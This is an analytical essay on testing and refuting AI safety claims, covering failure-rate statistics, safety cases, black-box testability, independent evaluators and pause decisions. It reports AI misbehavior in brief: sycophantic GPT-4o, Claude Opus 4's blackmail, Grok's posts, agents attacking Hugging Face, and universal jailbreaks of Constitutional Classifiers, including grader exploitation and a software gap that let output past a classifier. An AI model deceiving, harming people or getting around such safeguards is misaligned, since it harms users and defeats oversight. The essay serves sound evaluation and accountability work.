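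The two views are compatible, and readers can weigh a company's statement without settling its motives. A company would probably call a failure isolated and already fixed whether or not this was true, so the statement alone is weak evidence. An admission that hurts the company is better evidence, because the company had less reason to make it if it was false. Examples include Lee's admission of an oversight, Musk's remark about the foundation model, Anthropic's account of persistence, and OpenAI's admission that it had released the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

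Even a candid company chooses which records to examine and which results to publish. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called it "encouraging" that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed the October incidents, but said the incidents underscored the need for independent verification. The police had their own copy of the false tip Claude sent. The public had Grok's July 2025 posts and xAI's three instructions, but only xAI had the results of its ablations.

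## From "never" to "rarely": replacing universal claims with rates

A developer can also accept that a failure was real and say that such failures are rare. This keeps the five assumptions and changes the safety claim. "The assistant never discloses account details" becomes a rate claim, such as "it discloses them in at most 1 in 10,000 emails". One leak refutes the first claim but not the second. The change is often an improvement, because few universal claims about language models are true. But a rate claim is harder to refute, and a developer under pressure may prefer it for that reason.

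### When to give up a rate claim

Strictly speaking, no number of failures contradicts a rate claim. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, though the probability is tiny. This was a problem for Popper because he held that scientific theories must be falsifiable, and physics is full of probabilities. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he proposed another rule, that scientists should not attribute to luck an effect they can reproduce at will. In practice, they have to choose how improbable a result must be before they reject the claim.

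Suppose the supplier claims a leak rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the bank tests the assistant on 1,000 emails. If the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and the trials are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.095. The table compares this with the probability for an assistant that leaks ten times as often.

| Leaks in 1,000 emails | Probability if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
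|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| At least 2 | 0.0047 | 0.26 |
| At least 3 | 0.00015 | 0.08 |

One leak is weak evidence against the claim, since nearly one test in ten would produce at least one leak even if the claim were true. Three leaks justify rejecting it. Following Popper, the bank could then test 1,000 new emails. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more leaks in each test would be about 1 in 40 million.

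The last column shows the drawback of a cautious rule. If the bank rejects the claim only after three leaks, it will almost never reject a true claim, but it will miss an assistant that leaks ten times too often 92 percent of the time. With a larger test of 30,000 emails and a rule to reject the claim at nine leaks, the bank would wrongly reject the claim in about 0.4 percent of tests if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, and it would almost always catch a rate ten times higher. It would catch a rate of 2 in 10,000 only about 15 percent of the time. By Mayo's standard, passing this test is good evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000 but poor evidence against one of 2 in 10,000.

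### The assumptions return

The figure of 0.00015 depends on auxiliary assumptions too, so three leaks refute a bundle, just as one leak does for a universal claim.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the bank's 1,000 emails were ten lightly reworded versions of each of 100 emails, and that the assistant leaks in reply to either all ten versions or none. If 1 in 10,000 emails still causes a leak on average, the probability of three or more leaks rises to about 1 percent, more than sixty times the original figure. The three leaks may therefore be a single failure counted three times.

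The grader also has to be reliable. If the program that reads the replies wrongly reports a leak once in 500 emails, it will report three or more leaks in about a third of all tests of an assistant that never leaks. A grader that misses real leaks makes the assistant look safer than it is. To support a claimed leak rate of 1 in 10,000, the bank needs either a grader that makes mistakes much less often than that or people to check every reported leak and a sample of the other replies.

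Finally, the test emails have to resemble the ones customers send. A rate measured on tidy emails written by the supplier's staff is weak evidence of the rate on angry emails, forwarded threads or emails with attachments.

A Dutch murder case shows how such calculations can mislead. In 2003, a court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison for killing patients. A statistician had calculated for the prosecution that, if only chance were involved, the probability of her being on duty for so many deaths and resuscitations was less than 1 in 342 million. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) explicitly treats this as a case of the Duhem–Quine problem. The calculation assumed, among other things, that every nurse was equally likely to witness an incident on any shift. But more patients die at night, and terminally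 ill patients often die in the presence of a nurse they feel comfortable with. The improbable result could therefore mean that an assumption was false.

The statistician had also multiplied the probabilities from three wards. By that method, an average nurse who worked on a hundred wards, with a probability of one half on each, would get a combined probability near zero. He had also used the incidents at the first hospital twice, once to identify de Berk as a suspect and again to test the suspicion. When Meester and colleagues used only the data from the second hospital, they got a probability of 0.022, well above the statistician's own threshold of 0.001. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, allowed for innocent differences between nurses, which changed the estimate from 1 in 342 million to about 1 in 49. *Healthcare serial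 killer or coincidence?* (2022) describes how a court acquitted de Berk in 2010, after new medical evidence had also emerged.

A bank makes the same mistake of using its data twice if it notices a bad week and then tests whether that week was unusual. It should treat the bad week as a reason to collect new data, and choose the test before looking at the new data.

### Averages and attackers

An assistant that leaks on an average of 1 in 10,000 emails could have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking on every email, or it could leak every time on one email in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both kinds of assistant would get the same average score in a large test, but an attacker who finds an email that triggers the second kind can make it leak whenever they like. A rate claim describes the inputs that people happened to send, so it may not hold for inputs chosen by an attacker.

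Attackers can also try again. If a defense stops all but 4.4 percent of attacks, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but this may not protect the defender, because attackers learn from their failures, as in Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

Even without attackers, a tiny failure rate can be too high. A service that handles a billion conversations a week and fails in 1 of every 100 million will fail about ten times a week. That would be excellent if each failure were a wrong birthplace, but not if each one gave a stranger usable instructions for making a pathogen. If society could tolerate one such failure in a century, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 5 trillion. By the rule of three, showing directly that the rate is that low would take about 16 trillion tests without a failure.

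### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has had to account for these problems when describing its defenses against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. To train them, the researchers wrote a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a language model generate examples of each.

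Their claim was about universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain, such as chemical weapons. They focused on these because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was the success rate of their best tester. The chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps in a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation again assumes that the steps are independent, which would be false for a universal jailbreak because the same method would work on every step.

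The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours on it, but none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions in that much detail. Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is fair if the claim is that the system gives no dangerous help, but Sharma and colleagues claimed less than that and reported the partial successes.

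The trial also raised familiar disputes about what had failed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output. The classifier was not at fault, but the system the testers used still failed. Many of the highest-scoring reports had exploited the automated grader instead of the defense, for example with very long answers that earned points simply by being long, and this made the defense look worse than it was.

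A claimed failure rate means little without the refusal rate, because a system that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent.

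In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system in a contest with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations with it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged under its contest guidelines that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

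Four successes in 300,000 conversations is a rate of about 1 in 75,000, but this rate measures how often the search for a jailbreak succeeded. Anyone who has the universal jailbreak can get answers to all eight questions and share the method with others. The grading was also too inaccurate to measure such small rates. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of submissions, about 200 times the rate of success per conversation.

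The jailbreak refuted the claim that the defense stops universal jailbreaks, which many readers might have inferred from the earlier trial. Anthropic had never claimed this, and it warned when it opened the challenge that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak. The statement that no tester had found one in the earlier trial is still true, because it only reported the result of a past search.

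### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a different measure for the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They compared four systems by how often testers found a "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
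|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that reads questions and answers together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The final version refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic during a month-long trial. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final version's rate of vulnerabilities as the lowest of any technique the company had evaluated. The rate is the lowest, but the counts are too small to show that the final version is the most robust. Testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48 percent of the time if the final version were no better than the second system in the table, and 12 percent of the time if it were no better than the previous design. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, although testers build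 each attempt on the last.

The rate also depends on who is attacking. No tester in the reward program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The British government's AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though the expert time required is rising for some models.

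That suggests that claims about defenses against attackers would be better if they stated how much work an attack takes. The one vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find. If a developer claimed that no expert could find a universal jailbreak in under 30 hours, an outsider who found one in an afternoon would refute the claim. "No universal jailbreak yet discovered", as Anthropic put it, is informative when the developer also reports the attackers' hours and skill, but a later discovery makes it outdated without contradicting it.

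### Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not claim that the model was immune to jailbreaks. Within days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said they had "liberated" it and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

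When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over another reported jailbreak, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model but that someone probably would, and that it had said so at release. It was therefore not retreating from a claim of "never", and it had first distinguished narrow from universal jailbreaks more than a year earlier.

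After the failure, Anthropic added more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which explains that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a "minor" jailbreak, a category for requests that the classifiers block only as a precaution. It had independent evidence for this, because every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Outsiders with the report can check this. But Anthropic gave the 99 percent figure for the repaired classifier without stating what rate would have been too low.

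In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Evaluators may raise the initial score but not lower it, which leaves less room to excuse a failure later. The scale should also help people agree on which failures need urgent action.

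However, a jailbreak's severity depends on the technology available at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring severity this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it could make the claim that a model has had no serious jailbreaks easier to defend simply because other companies' models have improved.

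Safeguards also change. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms. After that, a failure rate measured in June no longer described the product, unless someone showed that removing the blocks had not changed the rate. The November announcement of Fable 5.2 described its safeguards against misuse as "strong". One jailbreak would not refute this description, because a strong safeguard can fail, but neither the word nor the announcement's summary of the safeguards indicates how many jailbreaks would.

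OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave similar room for judgment in the risk policies they published in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a case that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. Neither policy sets a failure rate above which the safeguards are inadequate. These policies are more realistic than a promise that nothing will go wrong, but an outsider who finds a jailbreak can't use them to tell whether the company has missed its own standard.

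### Honest and evasive retreats

Suppose the bank's supplier claimed that the assistant never leaks, and after a leak it replies that leaks are "extremely rare". No later leak could refute this, because the supplier has not said how rare, among which emails, or what result would change its mind. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's copying of newspaper articles as a "rare bug" has the same weakness. Giving a number isn't enough either. Google reported a rate of one policy violation in 7 million for AI Overviews, but only after the embarrassing answers had appeared, and it set no limit that would count as failure.

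An honest supplier would admit that the universal claim was false and, before running a new test, state a maximum leak rate, the population of emails it applies to, and a rejection rule. For example, it could claim a leak rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for emails that the public sends to the service address, and agree to withdraw the claim if a random sample of 30,000 contains nine or more leaks. The supplier may use the first leak to choose the rate, but it can't count the emails that suggested the rate as a test of it. If it later raises the limit to 1 in 1,000, and then to 1 in 100, each claim may be testable, but the series is degenerating in Lakatos's sense.

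Constitutional Classifiers only partly meet this standard. Anthropic defined universal jailbreaks and its scoring before the public challenge, published the result that went against it, and reported refusals alongside failures. But it did not say how many jailbreaks, or how few hours of work to find one, would lead it to call the defense inadequate, so critics who use the results to judge the system have to choose their own threshold.

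### Were rates always the right kind of claim?

Engineers in other fields have long used failure rates instead of claiming that failures never happen. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. People don't take a single engine failure as proof that flying is unsafe. On this view, "our model never does this" was always a badly formed claim, and replacing "never" with a rate corrects it.

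The aviation comparison supports using rates, but it also shows how much work they require. By the rule of three, testing the aviation figure directly would take 3 billion hours of flight without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and either can keep the plane in the air, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, provided the failures are independent. A shared fault would make this calculation wrong, so engineers check for shared faults. Aviation regulators do not rely on a numerical failure rate for software, the part of an aircraft most like a language model. They require more rigorous development and checking for software whose errors would have worse consequences. Unlike aircraft parts, language models can also face opponents who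 try thousands of inputs to find one that causes a failure.

Some safety claims can still reasonably use "never". If the bank gives the assistant no access to account balances, the supplier can claim that the assistant never discloses a balance from the bank's records, and defend this by showing how the software controls access. A single genuine leak from those records would then refute the claim, and the bank would know to look for a flaw in the access controls.

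## Fixing the assumptions before a failure, and acting before blame is settled

A rejection rule for a leak rate works because the supplier and the bank agree on it before the test. They can do the same for the five assumptions by writing into the contract what will count as a genuine record, an email in scope, and so on.

| Assumption | What the contract could fix | What they could still dispute |
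|---|---|---|
| Genuine record | A reply counts if the bank's mail server has a copy | Whether the server's records are complete |
| Input in scope | Any email to the service address counts, including one with hidden text | Very little |
| Output was misbehavior | Giving account details to anyone the customer's file does not authorize | Whether the file was up to date |
| Realistic setup | A staged leak counts unless the assistant leaks far less often when the names are realistic | Whether the new names were realistic enough |
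| Right object tested | Only tests of the installed service count, and the log must give the version | Whether a later version has the same fault |

Duhem's argument still applies, because agreeing on an assumption doesn't make it true. But the supplier now has to propose its exclusions in advance, when the bank can still refuse to sign. It can no longer save its claim by deciding after a leak what "ordinary correspondence" meant, so the remaining disputes are mostly about facts.

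### Declared assumptions and safety cases

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to demand something similar from AI developers. A developer whose safety argument relies on tests would publish the argument's assumptions and a justification for each, except where publication would be dangerous. Outside experts would then judge whether the justifications were good enough for development to continue.

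Some of the assumptions in *Declare and Justify* concern future models. Developers often plan to watch for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. This plan assumes that the precursors come first and that the gap is long enough for someone to notice them and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously.

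They are more hopeful about testing whether criminals could misuse an existing model. The testers need to find only what human attackers could find, and the developer can give them advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning. If the worry is that the model will cause harm by itself, the testers would have to find everything it can do. Their follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives an example of how much a test can miss. In a security test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of one type. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

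These assumptions mainly protect the public from a system wrongly judged safe, while the five in the bank's contract stop a developer from explaining away a failure, so a regulator would need both lists. If several of the assumptions can't be justified today, the proposal would require a strict regulator to halt much of the work on the most advanced models.

A safety case is a natural place to record assumptions. Safety engineers also record defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if correct. Suppose the supplier argues that the assistant can't disclose balances because a filter checks all outgoing mail. A reviewer might add the defeater that the filter may be unable to read tables. The supplier then has to test this, fix the filter, or record the doubt as unresolved. If the assistant later discloses a balance in a table, nobody can call the cause unforeseeable. If it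 discloses one by a route nobody had listed, the list was incomplete, and the bank should trust the rest of the argument less.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for advanced AI have borrowed the name from other industries but not most of the method. British nuclear engineers began using safety cases formally in 1965, and engineers normally maintain one from the start of a design until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written about cases that a developer would assemble when it is ready to release a model. In aviation, crash-free test flights are only one part of the argument, and the rest comes from decisions made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that goes straight from test evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without the connecting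 argument that would have contained the auxiliary assumptions.

The criticism about timing matters because a developer who writes the safety case after seeing the test results can choose assumptions that suit the results. But it is hard to say what a case written before testing would contain, because AI developers often can't predict how a training decision will affect a model's behavior until they test it. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, usually know why a part is strong enough.

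### Which claims can a test refute?

Listing assumptions doesn't help if no test could refute the claim itself. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) work out which requirements a tester can refute by observing what a system does without looking inside it. They distinguish prohibitions, which forbid certain behaviors, from obligations, which require the system to be capable of certain behaviors. Removing behaviors from a system can't make it violate a prohibition, and adding them can't make it violate an obligation.

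They call a requirement refutable if, for every system that violates it, a tester could observe something that no system satisfying the requirement could produce. Their first theorem is that only prohibitions are refutable. A tester sees some of what a system does and can't conclude from this that it would never do something else, even if the tester can run infinitely many tests.

Suppose a customer emails the bank to report a lost card. Call this email input 1. Reply 0 gives the emergency number, and reply 1 promises a call tomorrow. The bank requires only that the assistant be capable of giving the number, so the pair (1, 0) must be among its possible behaviors. A tester sends the email and gets reply 1. If these are the only two replies, the assistant's possible behaviors for this email are one of two sets:

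{(1, 1)} or {(1, 0), (1, 1)}

An assistant with the second set sometimes gives the number, so the test does not refute the requirement. If the bank had instead forbidden reply 1, the same test would have refuted that requirement, because both sets contain (1, 1).

If we also assume that the assistant always replies, and always gives the same reply to the same email, we eliminate the second set, and the test refutes the original requirement. Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that whenever an assumption makes a requirement refutable, there is a prohibition that systems satisfying the assumption violate exactly when they violate the requirement. The tester can then try to refute the prohibition.

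But the added assumption is one more that could be wrong, and for a language model it usually is. Tests can't establish it, because "never give two different replies to the same email" is itself a prohibition, and tests can refute a prohibition but not verify it. To establish the assumption, someone would have to examine the software.

The theorem doesn't contradict Duhem, because it assumes that the observation really came from the system and that everyone agrees what the requirement forbids. People dispute both after an AI failure. The basic model also leaves out probabilities, so it doesn't cover claims about rates. But it helps in wording a claim. One genuine log can refute "the assistant never tells a customer with a lost card to wait", whereas "the assistant is able to help with lost cards" is consistent with any number of bad replies.

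### Who should judge?

Even with an agreed list, someone has to decide whether the assumptions were true, and the developer usually holds the evidence. Independent checks are also rare in AI alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. This was a pilot in which one person classified the papers, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

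In the autumn of 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had received access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, although it could have vetoed METR's earlier review. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

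The first results came out on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So the arrangement did allow METR to publish a disagreement. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check its reasoning. The evaluators saw the hidden evidence but still faced Duhem's problem, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to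 combine it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outsiders "employee level" access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and praised the choice of assessors, but said the program did not fulfill Altman's pledge.

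Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce staff six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests, using a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce takes no payment. It can publish which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which six people will spend four months studying models during training, testing and internal use, and can publicly explain the limits on their work.

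The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. In September, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had cited that attack as a problem that arose too early in development for tests of a finished model to catch. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, the board committee would learn of it, but Transluce couldn't report it to the public.

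Evaluators inside a company can help most with the factual assumptions, such as whether a record is genuine and which version produced it, but the developer still has to define the terms of its claim.

### Acting before the diagnosis

The bank can't wait for all this before deciding whether to keep the assistant running. Its customers depend on the whole bundle, so it makes no difference to them which part failed. The bank needs to know whether the fault is still there, whoever caused it. Similarly, Hugging Face did not need to know what goal the agents were pursuing before shutting them out.

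Let p be the probability that the fault remains in the service, H the harm to expect during the investigation if it does, and C the cost of pausing for that long. A simple rule is to pause when

p × H > C

Suppose the investigation will take two weeks. If the installed assistant leaks, the bank expects $200,000 of harm in that time, and having staff answer the emails instead would cost $30,000. Pausing the assistant is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it leaks is above 15 percent. In the earlier example, after a leak that might have come from a stripped-down copy, there was a 22 percent chance that the installed assistant was at fault. The expected harm is 0.22 × $200,000, or $44,000, so the bank should pause the assistant, even though it thinks the supplier's excuse is probably right. If the tester's records then confirm that the copy had no system prompt, the probability falls back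 to 10 percent and the expected harm to $20,000, so the bank can switch the assistant on again.

The bank may also have cheaper options than a full pause. If it can cut off the assistant's access to balances for $5,000 while the assistant keeps answering other emails, that is worth doing at any probability above 2.5 percent.

A failure can happen again while people argue about its cause, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing could point to the airline's maintenance, and to the previous flight, whose crew had faced the same problem and landed safely. Critics blamed Boeing for relying on a single sensor and not telling pilots about the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)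 ordered that pilots be reminded of an emergency procedure, and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

Indonesian investigators published their final report that October, a year after the first crash, and attributed it to a combination of design, maintenance and crew actions. Boeing's explanation was partly right, but it gave passengers little protection, because other airlines also had imperfect maintenance and pilots who might react too slowly, and the software was unchanged. The probability that the fault remained was close to 1. The uncertain quantity was H. If officials had put the chance of another crash before the repair at 5 percent, with about 150 people on board, they would have had to weigh 7 or 8 expected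 deaths against grounding several hundred planes for months. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed the software. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

The example is easy to misuse because we know about the second crash. Airlines report many malfunctions that nobody fully explains, and grounding a fleet after each one would push some travelers onto the roads, where the risk of death is higher. Pausing an AI system can also do harm if people rely on it to catch fraud or answer urgent questions. If every report led to a shutdown, a competitor could shut down the bank's assistant by forging a log, and the supplier's staff would have a strong reason not to report real failures.

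The rule accounts for these costs because they raise C, and it accounts for a report that is probably forged because p is then small. Its main weakness is that the company running the system usually estimates all three numbers. The company pays most of the cost of a pause, while other people suffer much of the harm, so it will be tempted to set p and H too low. The bank and its supplier could limit this by agreeing in advance on what triggers a pause and what evidence ends it.

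### The same demand on predictions of catastrophe

If H is large enough, the rule recommends a pause even when p is tiny. People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone therefore have to give good reasons for their p, and their critics say they have protected their theory from refutation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that AI trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences and wipe out humanity. (This is Matthew Barnett; Peter Barnett, who cowrote *Declare and Justify*, did so at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky cofounded.)

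Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about the weaker AI systems that exist now, without demanding a murderous superintelligence as evidence. If the theory predicts nothing about these systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that language models would be so easy to make friendly, but later maintained that their views had always been compatible with this. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the theory is, in Laudan's terms, merely compatible with the evidence.

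Yudkowsky replies to such charges that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. A beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. He and Soares also argue that friendly behavior in today's models is weak evidence, because developers train models until they act that way. In their view, the decisive test comes only when an AI is powerful enough to win. A commenter defending such arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum added that when researchers demonstrate bad behavior in a current model, people dismiss the setup as artificial.

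The chess analogy shows that a theory can be sound without predicting every step. But we trust the prediction about the champion because of thousands of earlier games, and we have no such record for superintelligent AI. The commenter has a fair complaint, since a critic who excuses every bad result as unrealistic is also protecting a claim from refutation. Yudkowsky and Soares did cite some current evidence, including the blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behavior is human, not alien. But it is hard to see what behavior would count against their own "human drives" theory, since people have done nearly every bad thing a chatbot is likely to do.

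The theorem about black-box tests helps explain why both sides find this so difficult. "Some future AI will kill everyone" sets no deadline, so no number of harmless models can refute it. An observation could refute "No AI will ever do so", but it would come too late to be useful. Each side would therefore have to add assumptions about what we should see first. Yudkowsky and Soares could name a behavior that they expect from models of a certain ability by a certain date, and say how far its absence would lower their confidence. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by finding and fixing problems. They could say how many times a fault such as breaking into other companies' computers would have to return after a repair before they abandoned that expectation.
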